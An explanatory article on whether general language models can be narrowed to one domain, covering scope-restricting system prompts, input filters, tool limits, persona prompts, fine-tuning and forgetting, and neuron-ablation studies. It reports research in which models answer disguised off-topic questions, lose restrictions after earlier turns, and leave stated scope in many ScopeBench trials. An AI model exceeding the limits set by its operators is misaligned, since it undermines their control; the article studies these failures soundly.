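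| Model (English questions) | Accepts legitimate (%) | Refuses plain off-topic (%) | Refuses disguised off-topic (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.62 | 69.73 | 4.21 | 53.93 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.05 | 99.32 | 28.70 | 77.77 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14 | 99.91 | 76.44 | 79.96 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 | 97.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 | 97.45 |

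Qwen-3 235B recognised nearly every plain off-topic question, but it answered most of the same questions when they were disguised to look like its own subject. A test with only plain questions would have made it look almost perfect. Mistral 24B scored slightly higher because it refused far more of the disguised questions, but it also refused about a quarter of the legitimate ones, which a clinic using it to schedule appointments might not like.

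Llama's score improved without any change to its weights when Lei and colleagues added a reminder after the customer's message that directed the model back to its system prompt. Its refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.21 to 85.43 per cent and its score from 53.9 to 95.0, while it still accepted 98 per cent of legitimate questions. Asking the model to restate the question in its shortest form before replying raised the score only to 77.3. The reminder made Google's Gemma-3 27B refuse so many legitimate questions that its score fell by almost 13 points. Prompt length also mattered. Qwen-3 30B refused 30 per cent of plain off-topic questions with only the first paragraph of its prompt and 82 per cent with all eight.

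The model also conditions on the conversation so far, which can weaken the system prompt's restrictions. As a personnel assistant, Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6 per cent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 per cent after it had answered one disguised question. The weights and the prompt had not changed, so a firm that tests its scheduler only on opening messages may overestimate how narrow it is.

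These scores are for models from 2025, and the main developers have released several generations since. The table suggests that newer models would score higher, since the best commercial models were already far ahead of most of the open ones. More recent work tests harder boundaries. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) invented 30 companies, gave each a chatbot with the company's rules in its system prompt, and sent requests to which two or more rules applied at once. For example, a customer with diabetes might ask which lunch to order when the rules allow product descriptions but forbid personal medical advice. The right reply describes the lunches without giving the advice.

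Liu and colleagues found that five models made errors on 2 to 4 per cent of requests that tested one rule and 16 to 49 per cent of requests that tested several. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, but it still went wrong on 13 per cent of requests with a permitted part and a forbidden part. Three American cities' public chatbots failed 44 of 90 such tests. Liu and colleagues chose the requests to expose failures, so error rates in ordinary use would be lower, but nearly half of a sample of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots involved more than one rule. Models are no more reliable at following limits on what they may do than limits on what they may talk about. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) found that eight models kept within a stated scope in 34 to 87 per cent of trials when doing so meant leaving the task unfinished.

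A good prompt on a strong model probably handles entirely off-topic questions well enough for most businesses. The harder case for a clinic is a patient who asks to move an appointment and, in the same message, asks whether a rash is worth worrying about.

### A filter in front of the model

A firm need not rely on the prompt alone. It can put a second, much smaller program in front of the model to turn away messages on other subjects. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes such a filter as a function

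*F*(*S*, *U*) → {0, 1}

where *S* is the system prompt and *U* the user's message, and a result of 1 means off-topic. One version uses a language model with 33 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the model it protects. The filter can also return a probability, and the firm then decides how sure it must be before it blocks a message. A strict setting stops more tax questions and also more patients with oddly worded requests.

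With a filter in place, the hearing-aid question may never reach the general model, so the argument that the model must process a question to refuse it no longer applies. This is a good reply, and the filter narrows the product in a way that a prompt can't. The model now has a domain because of its position behind the filter, like the mechanism that only faces can reach.

The product as a whole, with its filter, model and calendar, has become domain-specific, but neither the filter nor the model is limited to the product's domain. The general model is as broad as before, and would answer the tax question if the firm moved the filter or the filter mistakenly let the question through. The filter has to accept text on any subject, though it makes only one yes-or-no decision about each message. A message that asks about both an appointment and a rash is therefore a problem, because the filter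 must either pass all of it or block the legitimate question about the appointment too.

A service can also be restricted by limiting its tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) defines a domain-specific agent as one designed for a fixed scope of tasks, with access only to the tools those tasks require. The scheduler meets this definition if it can access only the calendar. Tool limits are firmer than a prompt in one respect, because a system with no means of paying cannot make a payment, however a request is worded. They do not affect what the scheduler writes in its replies, and they would barely restrict a tax adviser, which mostly writes replies.

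### What a role does to knowledge

Many system prompts begin by telling the model that it is, for example, an experienced accountant or a cardiologist. If telling the model it is an accountant gave it an accountant's knowledge, or shut out everything else, the prompt would have a greater effect than argued so far.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions in six fields, with and without an expert role, and had another model score the answers out of five. Accuracy barely changed. It scored 4.05 both with no role and with a general instruction to be an expert, and about 4.0 with detailed roles matched to each question. The best-matched roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. The answers were also longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This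 suited people who wanted advice, especially in medicine and psychology, but the model did better with no role when someone only wanted a concept explained.

An expert role can even make a model less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that it lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent, and to 66.3 per cent when the description of the expert was long. In one of their examples, a model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when given the role of a mathematician. Roles did improve format and tone, and a safety monitor's role raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 53 to 71 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role strengthens habits from later training, when models learn to follow instructions, but interferes with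 recall of facts learned earlier.

The explanation is tentative, and both teams used fairly small or old models, so the exact figures may not apply to larger or newer ones. Still, the pattern fits the account of prompting as conditioning. A role changes how the model is likely to write, and sometimes also how well it retrieves what it knows. The missing facts are still in the weights, and the model can produce them again once the role is removed.

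A developer might also try to restrict a model's knowledge by telling it to play someone who lacks that knowledge. Checking whether this works is close to a direct test of encapsulation. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), five newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families played survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. Each real name was paired with an invented name of similar form, such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The characters always denied knowing the real items. Yet when the facts about a real item were favourable, they rated it about a third of a point higher than its invented counterpart on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap may come from real names sounding more real, and there was no human comparison group. Even so, asking a service what it knows is a poor way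 to find out which knowledge affects its answers.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied information in the input instead. In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror, and a companion asks what they said. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang wrote a second version of each scene with a different hiding place and subtracted the rate at which replies named that other place. Across 11 open models, characters used speech in a language they didn't know 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Still, most of the models could say correctly, when asked separately, what the character understood.

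Five of six commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, rarely made this mistake, but some of that success depended on the prompt's layout. When Zhang rearranged the prompt without changing what the character could hear, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from no leaks to 21 points above guessing. The reliable fix was to leave the forbidden information out of the input. A firm can do the same with its customers' files, but filtering the input can't remove what the base model learned in training.

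## What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which prompts and filters do not. In principle, it could remove the tax adviser's knowledge of cookery or Spanish as well as improve its tax answers. Some developers try to remove abilities, using methods designed to do so. More often, a firm just wants better tax answers and trains the model on its five thousand questions without considering its other abilities. Sometimes nearly all of those abilities survive. In other cases the model can no longer solve a school maths problem, though the ability may still be in the weights.

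### How much a small update can do

An adapter adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix *W*. The firm chooses the rank, which is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*. At rank 16, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adds 131,072 weights, which is 0.78 per cent of the 16.8 million in the original matrix.

The adapter can change every entry of *W*, not just 1 per cent of them, because the product *BA* is itself a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The rank limits only the variety of the changes. For an input *x*, the adapter first computes *Ax*, which is 16 numbers, and *B* then maps these to 4,096 outputs. The correction is therefore always a mixture of the same 16 patterns, but training can make it large. If the 16 numbers are large for almost every input, the adapter will disturb almost everything the model does.

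Even quite modest fine-tuning can make a model lose abilities outside the task it is trained on. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-64 adapter for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. They used 4,000 examples to train it to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, a task similar to sorting a clinic's scheduling messages. The model solved 39.3 per cent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, before this training and none afterwards.

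Adapters also don't reliably protect old abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 205 million weights on general web text and then on mathematical text, once with an adapter and once by changing all the weights. With the adapter, the model learned less of the mathematics and forgot more of the general text.

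A great advantage of an adapter is that the firm can subtract *BA* and recover the base model exactly, including its ability in competition mathematics. A firm that keeps its adapter in a separate file loses none of the base model's abilities, however the service scores while the adapter is on. But if the firm permanently adds *BA* into *W*, anyone who receives only the merged weights can't separate the two. Someone with a fully fine-tuned copy and no original can't recover the base model either. For both recipients, it matters whether the tuned weights alone still hold the base model's knowledge.

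### Wrappers around old abilities

An early study suggested that a model's existing abilities mostly survive fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning creates new abilities or only changes how a model uses existing ones. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so they worked with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They made some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

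In one task, a network that could already count the a's in a string was trained to count the b's. Jain and colleagues arranged some of the training data so that the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has three more b's than a's, the network can answer correctly by counting the a's as before and adding three. It then seems to have learned to count b's, but it gives wrong answers when the difference isn't three.

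Jain and colleagues called the added step a wrapper. If *f* is the old ability and *g* the wrapper, the network now computes

*g*(*f*(*x*))

where it used to compute *f*(*x*). Here *f* counts the a's and *g* adds three. Fine-tuning rarely altered *f*. The wrapper often occupied only a few weights or neurons, and when Jain and colleagues cut those away, the network went back to its old task. They could also read the old answers from its internal activity with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to that activity. When they trained the network again on some of its original data, the old ability revived after a few steps. An ability that had really gone would presumably take much longer to learn again.

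A tax adviser that no longer answers questions about cooking could be an example of this. The base model's method of answering would be *f*, and *g* would replace any answer about food with an apology.

These were toy problems, although Jain and colleagues found support for the same pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. They studied only gentle fine-tuning, with steps often ten to a thousand times smaller than those of the original training. They proposed the wrapper as a hypothesis for others to test on larger models, and it is a weaker guide to what happens when fine-tuning is long or uses larger steps.

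In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared three full-sized models that other researchers had tuned for medicine with the general models they were built on, using 100 million tokens of medical papers for each. They recorded which neurons were active in every layer and found that few changes were needed to turn the general model's pattern into the medical model's. They had expected the medical models to have more active neurons, since these might include extra specialized ones, but the proportions were about the same. The weights of each pair were also very similar.

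The small difference in weights could still have a large effect. For each medical model, Tanwar and colleagues calculated a tuning vector, which represents the direction in which fine-tuning had moved the weights, and then removed it. The average score on ten medical tests fell from 72.4 to 25.3 per cent for the model based on Llama 3, from 80.2 to 74.4 per cent for the one based on Qwen2.5, and from 79.3 to 78.9 per cent for the one based on Phi-3.5.

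The Llama model's score fell too far for lost medical knowledge alone to explain it. On several tests with four options per question, it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. Tanwar and colleagues found that models follow instructions badly without the vector. The Phi model's developers had started from a model that could already follow instructions, and there the vector made a difference of only half a point. Much of what domain training adds may therefore be a tendency to answer in the right way, on top of medical knowledge that the base model already had.

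Most of the new directions were in the feed-forward layers, which do much of the fact retrieval. Fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing directions in the attention layers, which move information from one token to another. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning makes a small addition to a largely unchanged model. But Tanwar and colleagues compared neurons only on medical text, so the comparison doesn't show how the medical models would handle non-medical text, such as a recipe.

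### Small losses and nearly total ones

Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, tested specialised models on tasks outside their speciality. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that handles pictures as well as text, to name species, with separate runs for squirrels, damselflies, birds and crop pests. Each run changed all the weights except those of the part that first processes the image. The bird model's accuracy on birds rose from 5.2 to 79.9 per cent, while its score on MMBench, a general test of understanding pictures, fell from 77.5 to 75.5. The other three models scored between 76.2 and 76.8 on MMBench, a drop of about one point.

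The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the RecGPT Team taught a general model, Qwen3-14B, to read and write product codes for recommendations on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The team added 65,536 new tokens to the model's vocabulary and used them in pairs to identify products. It then trained the model to translate between codes and descriptions and to predict what a customer would click on next. It trained two versions, one with general text mixed in (about 10 per cent in the first stage and 20 per cent in the second) and one without.

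The version with general text scored close to the original model. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 94.31 to 92.65 per cent, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell by 2.65 points. The version without general text scored 4.70 per cent on GSM8K and 0.12 per cent on MMLU. On a test of following instructions, it scored 23.29 per cent, compared with 81.52 per cent for the original model.

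The narrower version translated codes as well as the other one, but it was worse at making recommendations, which also requires some understanding of why people buy things. Its hit rate for the categories that customers went on to click was 0.2250, against 0.3050 for the other version.

A model that had lost all its subject knowledge but still answered A, B, C or D would score about 25 per cent on a multiple-choice exam by chance. The recommender scored 0.12 per cent, or roughly one question in 800, so it can hardly ever have given a valid answer. Perhaps it replied with product codes, or in some other format from its training. The score is good evidence that the recommender can't complete the exam, but it doesn't help much in judging how much law or history remains in its weights.

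Several differences might explain why one kind of training did so little harm and the other so much. Park and colleagues used at most 15,178 images per run, and their questions and answers were in ordinary English, whereas the product codes were a new set of symbols that Qwen3-14B had to learn from scratch. The base models and the general tests also differed. Neither result is a reliable guide to how much harm specialisation typically does.

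### How training can hide a fact

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) set up a case in which they could tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. They invented 4,000 people, each with a name and six facts, such as a birthplace, an employer and a university. For each type of fact, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. If Boston was in group A's half, nobody in group B was born there. They then trained a small network of the kind behind language models until it knew all the facts about both groups.

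Palit and colleagues then trained the network only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group B stayed mostly intact, but recall of group A fell to 12 per cent before the network had learned the new facts. Recall of group A then partly recovered, even though the training data still contained only new people, before declining again, slowly and permanently.

Training on people outside group A can't teach a network where group A's members were born, so any of those birthplaces it recovered must have been in its weights all along. Researchers call this kind of loss spurious forgetting. Palit and colleagues also checked directly when recall was lowest, by ranking only the answers in group A's half. The right answer still came first for 86 per cent of the facts. A right answer such as Boston still ranked above the other cities in its half, but below cities from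 the other half.

A fact becomes hidden in this way because questions of the same type have similar internal representations. When the network processes a question about someone's birthplace, it produces a row of numbers, which the last layer uses to score every possible answer. Some of this representation is common to all birthplace questions, and some is specific to the person. A change to the weights that shifts the representations for the new people will also shift those for the earlier ones, through the part they share.

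To work out the mathematics, Palit and colleagues reduced the network to a simple memory with two layers. Let *hₐ* be the representation of an old fact *a*. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, measure how much all the questions have in common, and let *δ* be the average error signal from the new facts. Then, to a good approximation,

rate of change of *hₐ* = −*αδ*

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move in the same direction at the same speed. This shared movement disappears when *α* is zero. Its direction depends on the new answers. When they all lie in group B's half, the shift favours that half. When Palit and colleagues drew the new answers from both halves, the shift no longer favoured either one, and the network forgot old facts only gradually.

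A shift common to many answers can hide a fact without destroying it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the network scores cities as a person's birthplace and gives Boston, the correct answer, 8 points. Denver, in the same half of the cities, gets 3 points, and Leeds, in the other half, gets 4. A shift then adds 6 points to every city in Leeds's half. Leeds now scores highest with 10, so the network answers wrongly, but Boston is still 5 points ahead of Denver. Without the extra 6 points, Boston would score highest again.

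Palit and colleagues did this subtraction on their trained network. For each type of fact, they averaged the change in the scores over group A and subtracted that average. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

### Why some of it comes back

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step that rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose a representation has a common part of length *s* and an individual part of length *σ*, at right angles to each other. After rescaling to length 1, the individual part has length

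*σ* / √(*s*² + *σ*²)

This value is 1 when there is no common part and about 0.71 when *s* is as large as *σ*. A growing shift therefore reduces the part that distinguishes one person from another.

Early in training, squeezing it out helps. The network is confidently wrong about the new people, because their individual parts point to wrong answers, so it does better with less of them. Later it learns who was born where, and the shift starts to get in the way. Palit and colleagues showed that the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

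*σm*₁ − *sm*₂

where *m*₁ measures how much the common direction favours the right answers for the new people, and *m*₂ measures the same for their individual parts. After the first few steps *m*₁ is close to zero, because the common direction can pick the right half but not the right city. The outcome then depends on *m*₂, which starts out negative and makes the shift grow. As the network learns the new people, *m*₂ turns positive and the shift retreats. The old representations move back with the new ones, and group A's facts reappear. In the simple memory without normalisation, the *m*₂ term drops out and the facts stayed hidden.

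The slow decline has a different cause. Besides contributing to the common shift, every new fact leaves a small change of its own, which affects each old fact differently. When the simple memory got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer for the most similar new fact as the answer for a random new one. Nothing in the training reverses these changes. When recall of group A was at its lowest, cancelling the common part of the update raised it from 17 to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 steps, the same remedy raised recall only to 91 per cent, so by this test the network had lost the other 9 per cent.

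Training on a few old facts reduced the collapse in recall but did little to prevent the slow loss. When Palit and colleagues kept 16 of the memory's 128 old facts in the training data, recall of the other 112 fell to 50 per cent at its lowest point instead of 17 per cent, and ended at 62 per cent instead of 54 per cent.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, because a real language model's facts aren't sorted into halves. They trained it on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts it had already learned. When the new facts concerned invented people with random employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and eroded as before. It never recovered when the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, even after the model had learned every new fact.

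The difference is probably that a car's name is a clue to its maker, while an invented person's name is no clue to their employer. The common direction therefore keeps helping with products, and training does not push the model to remove it. Most of the old facts were still in the model, and they came back when Palit and colleagues removed only the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. A change along one direction is a rank-1 update, the smallest that an adapter can make, so even a tiny update can hide many facts.

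Tax questions are more like the products than the invented people, because a question's wording reveals a lot about the kind of answer it needs. If the result carries over to tax, a firm can't count on more tax training to bring back what earlier tax training has hidden. Whether it carries over is far from certain, since Palit and colleagues tested one pretrained model and studied the recall of single facts, which is much simpler than solving an equation or translating a letter. They also expect the recovery from normalisation to be weaker with real data, although the collapse may be more general.

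### When there is no room left

A model can also lose old knowledge because it lacks room for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model stores between two and four bits of information per weight, so a model with six million weights can store 12 to 24 million bits, or at most about three megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens of text per weight and another on 17,000 tokens per weight. They then taught both Spanish while penalizing any change in their predictions on text similar to their original training data.

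The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one improved in one language only by getting worse in the other. A strong penalty protected its English, but its Spanish stayed poor. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting by the models' predictions, which can't by themselves show whether a fact is hidden or overwritten. But if a removable shift had been the only cause, the penalty should have let the model keep both languages, so a lack of space in the model is the better explanation here.

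The result matters for cheap services because small models cost less to run, and developers make up for their size by training them for longer, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. The small model a firm would want for a simple scheduler may therefore be the kind with the least capacity to learn anything new from fine-tuning.

If the model has room, a firm can prevent most of the loss of general knowledge. When a firm's AI adviser does forget, the firm has often just not taken the steps to prevent it. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They had no access to the model's original training data, so they had it generate a substitute. Given only the marker that begins a text, it produced medical abstracts, fairy tales and bits of Python, much like the web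 pages it had presumably learned from. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on these samples almost completely prevented losses on three general exams. Smaller training steps also reduced forgetting but slowed training.

### A repair that also teaches

Tang and colleagues tried to restore the general abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of 12 domains, from detecting hate speech to writing database queries, and measured the results on 15 general tests of science, common sense, logic, mathematics and programming. They kept each tuned model's weights fixed and attached a small repair network, about 0.13 per cent of the model's size. The network takes the model's internal activity as input and adds a correction just before the model calculates its next token. A gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed from the prompt,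 sets the strength of the correction. It should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for questions in the model's own domain.

To avoid training a new repair network for every service, Tang and colleagues trained another network to generate the repair network's weights. This generator takes as input a fingerprint of the tuned model, which is the average difference between the tuned model's activity and the base model's on 150 general prompts. They trained the generator on models tuned on nine of the domains and tested it on models from the other three. In the main experiment, those three were sorting contract clauses, sorting voice-assistant requests and answering reading-comprehension questions that require some arithmetic.

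Across these three domains, the repaired models reached 93.4 per cent of the base models' average score on 15 general tests and kept 99.5 per cent of their own domain score. The unrepaired models already reached about 82 per cent of the base score, so the repair closed roughly three-fifths of the gap.

| Training domain | Qwen, tuned | Qwen, repaired | Llama, tuned | Llama, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
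| None (base model) | 63.3 | n/a | 57.1 | n/a |
| Contract clauses | 52.6 | 61.2 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
| Voice-assistant requests | 46.2 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Questions about passages | 63.1 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 55.9 |

Fine-tuning a model to choose among seven labels did more harm than fine-tuning it to answer questions about passages. This would fit the mechanism Palit and colleagues describe, since seven labels are a very concentrated set of answers, but Tang and colleagues did not test for that mechanism.

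Scores on individual tests changed much more than the averages. The Qwen model that had dropped from 39.3 to zero on MATH recovered to 35.8 with the repair. On MBPP, a programming test, it had fallen from 63.8 to zero and recovered only to 23.2. The Llama model tuned on contract clauses fell from 64.0 to 28.1 on MMLU, and the repair raised that to 28.4, still close to the score expected from guessing.

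The MATH result does not prove that the models had kept their mathematical ability all along, because Tang and colleagues trained the repair on labelled examples for the same 15 tests, including 7,466 mathematics problems and 21,752 MMLU questions. The repair could therefore have taught the models new things as well as restored what they had lost. It clearly did so in places. After repair, the Qwen model tuned on passages scored 70.4 per cent on a set of school science questions where the base model had scored 51.4, a gain that restoring lost knowledge could not explain. Tang and colleagues also tried one shared repair for all the Qwen models, with no fingerprint. The general average was only 2.24 points lower, so most of the benefit evidently did not depend on what a particular model had lost.

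On the other hand, the repair network can hardly be doing competition mathematics by itself, since it has fewer than ten million weights and the model beside it has seven billion. Tang and colleagues asked how many ways there are to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The base model divided 7! by 2! twice, once for the two L's and once for the two E's, and got the correct answer, 1,260. After training on voice-assistant commands, the model allowed only for the E's and answered 2,520. The repaired model got it right. It seems much more likely that the tuned model slipped in using a method it still had than that it no longer had the method.

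A further experiment could separate the two explanations by attaching the same repair network, trained on the same examples, to a model of the same size that had never learned mathematics. If that model also reached 35 per cent, the ability would come from the repair network's training. If it stayed near zero, the tuned Qwen model must have supplied most of the ability.

### Telling a lost ability from a hidden one

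When a model fine-tuned to give tax advice fails at something its base model could do, the best evidence that it still has the ability comes from a fix that adds no information about that ability. Palit and colleagues found their strongest direction by comparing the weights before and after training, without using any of the old facts. Jain and colleagues removed a few neurons. If an ability returns after a removal like that, the weights held it throughout, and training had added a tendency that overrode it.

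Recovery after a few steps of retraining is weaker evidence that a model kept an ability, because the retraining examples may themselves teach it. It can still be convincing if a comparable model that never had the ability needs far more training to learn it. Recovery after training on thousands of labelled examples, as in the HyperRepair experiment, doesn't show whether the model kept the ability or relearned it. Failure to recover doesn't show that the ability is gone, either. The Llama model that scored 28.4 on MMLU after its repair may have kept much of its knowledge of law and history in a form that this repair couldn't recover. Removing its adapter would bring its score back to 64.0.

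A tax adviser that a firm builds by fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand questions, in small training steps, most likely keeps nearly all of the base model's abilities. If it refuses to discuss cookery, the refusal probably comes from a wrapper around the model, and if it scores poorly on a general exam, the main cause may be a shift towards tax answers. Real loss of ability is more likely when the base model is small and has little spare capacity, when training goes on for a long time, and when the data cover only tax. Narrow training can also change a model's general disposition, which needs separate tests.

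Even if fine-tuning does erase some of a model's knowledge, the loss may do little to make the adviser a specialist. When Palit and colleagues' simple memory learned new facts, its answers about old facts shifted towards the answers for the most similar new ones. If large models lose knowledge in the same way, an adviser trained on this year's British tax rules would be more likely to lose last year's rules, or the Irish ones, than something unrelated, such as a soup recipe.

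## Whether a general model has separate parts for separate subjects

The usual way to test whether a model keeps different subjects in different places is to damage it on purpose and see what stops working. This direct test is needed because similar facts can interfere with each other without having a place of their own. Training on this year's tax rules could therefore damage the model's knowledge of last year's rules before its knowledge of soup recipes, even if tax and soup aren't kept in separate places.

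### Damage as evidence

Neurologists have long reasoned this way about brain injuries, and Fodor drew on their work when he listed characteristic patterns of breakdown among the features of a module. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes people with global aphasia, a severe loss of language that usually follows a stroke or degeneration and leaves them with only a small set of words. Some of these people can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia show nearly the reverse, because they can still speak but lose ordinary knowledge, such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, and the loss shows even when they are tested with pictures.

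A strong case that two abilities depend on separate parts needs evidence in both directions. Suppose an injury ruins a patient's arithmetic but spares her spelling. Arithmetic may simply be harder, so that any injury would affect it first. A second patient who can add but can't spell rules that explanation out. Neuroscientists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

A stroke damages the brain along the paths of blood vessels, but a researcher with a model's weights can choose exactly what to damage. The target is usually a set of neurons. In a language model, a neuron is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer computes for every token, and a model with seven billion weights may have nearly half a million of them. To ablate a neuron, the researcher holds it at zero while the model takes a test. The weights don't change, so the damage ends with the test. Removing neurons anywhere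 in the model does some harm, so a careful experiment also removes the same number at random for comparison.

### Subjects, languages and code

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee used this method in *Decodable but Not Detachable* (2026) to look for parts that belong to one domain. They studied three models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and 939,008 neurons in total, on two sets of domains. The first set was academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences (including law), and elementary science. The second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

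They first measured how far each neuron favours one domain. If *M*(*d*, *n*) is the average size of neuron *n*'s activity on text from domain *d*, then the neuron's share for that domain is

*σ*(*d*, *n*) = *M*(*d*, *n*) / Σ *M*(*d*′, *n*)

where the sum runs over all four domains in the set. A neuron with no preference has a share of 25 per cent for each. One with an average activity of 3 on biomedicine and 1 on each of the other subjects has a share of 3/6, or 50 per cent, for biomedicine. Armstrong and colleagues called a neuron selective if its largest share was above 60 per cent.

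None of the 939,008 neurons passed for academic subjects. In every model, 99 per cent of neurons had a largest share of 38.8 per cent or less. Between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of neurons passed for languages and code, depending on the model.

A simple formula fitted to the neurons' activity could still identify the subject of a question more than 85 per cent of the time. The same neurons can be used for different subjects but be active in different patterns, just as a listener can tell Mozart from Ravel when the same orchestra plays both.

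The ablation results take the form of a damage matrix, a table with a row for each domain whose neurons the researchers removed and a column for each domain they then tested. For languages and code, each entry is

Δ(*a* → *b*) = loss on *b* without *a*'s neurons − loss on *b* without random neurons

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For subjects, Armstrong and colleagues used accuracy in place of the loss. For each domain they removed the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest shares, after setting aside a few very active neurons on which every kind of text depends. A model with fully separate parts would have large numbers on the diagonal of the table, where *a* and *b* are the same, and zeros everywhere else.

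The matrices for languages and code looked almost exactly like that. Removing a domain's own neurons raised the loss on that domain by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 in the three models, from smallest to largest, and changed the loss on the other domains by an average of no more than 0.06 in either direction. These losses are logarithms, so a rise of *x* means the model gives the correct next token a probability about *eˣ* times smaller. In the largest model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58, which makes the correct token about 5,300 times less likely. It raised the loss on English by 0.013, which makes the correct token about 1 per cent less likely.

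Removing the neurons associated with an academic subject hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much, on average, as on the others. Removing those for elementary science hurt performance on every subject. These results may show a faint division between subjects, but nothing like the separation seen in global aphasia.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English use different tokens, so training on one tends to adjust weights that matter little to the other. A question about cell respiration and a question about differential equations share most of their words and all of their grammar, so training on either adjusts much the same weights. This explanation fits the results well, but a proper test would require models trained on text whose vocabulary is divided in different ways.

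Removing the code neurons also made the models worse at maths. On a sample of 150 school maths problems written in ordinary English, it lowered the three models' scores by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. The smallest model, for instance, solved 36.0 per cent of the problems after random removal and 18.7 per cent without its code neurons. Removing the English neurons made much less difference in two of the three models. A firm that removed the code neurons from a tax adviser because accountants don't write programs might therefore also impair its arithmetic.

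### Four kinds of thinking

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found much clearer divisions, but they were looking for a different kind of division. They took their domains from brain research, which has found largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks from these four domains. Formal reasoning covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. A physical task might ask whether an iron chain sinks, and a social task might ask how Ali feels after losing a competition.

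They found the important neurons with attribution patching, which relies on pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. "The keys on the table" needs "are", and "The key on the table" needs "is". The model processes both versions, and each neuron gets a score:

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activity changed slightly. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference between "key" and "keys" and that response affects the verb. The calculation is an approximation, but it scores every neuron at once, which avoids the need for more than a million separate ablations even in the smallest of the six models.

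Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and compared the lists. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 460 within a domain and about 120 across domains. Even tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons.

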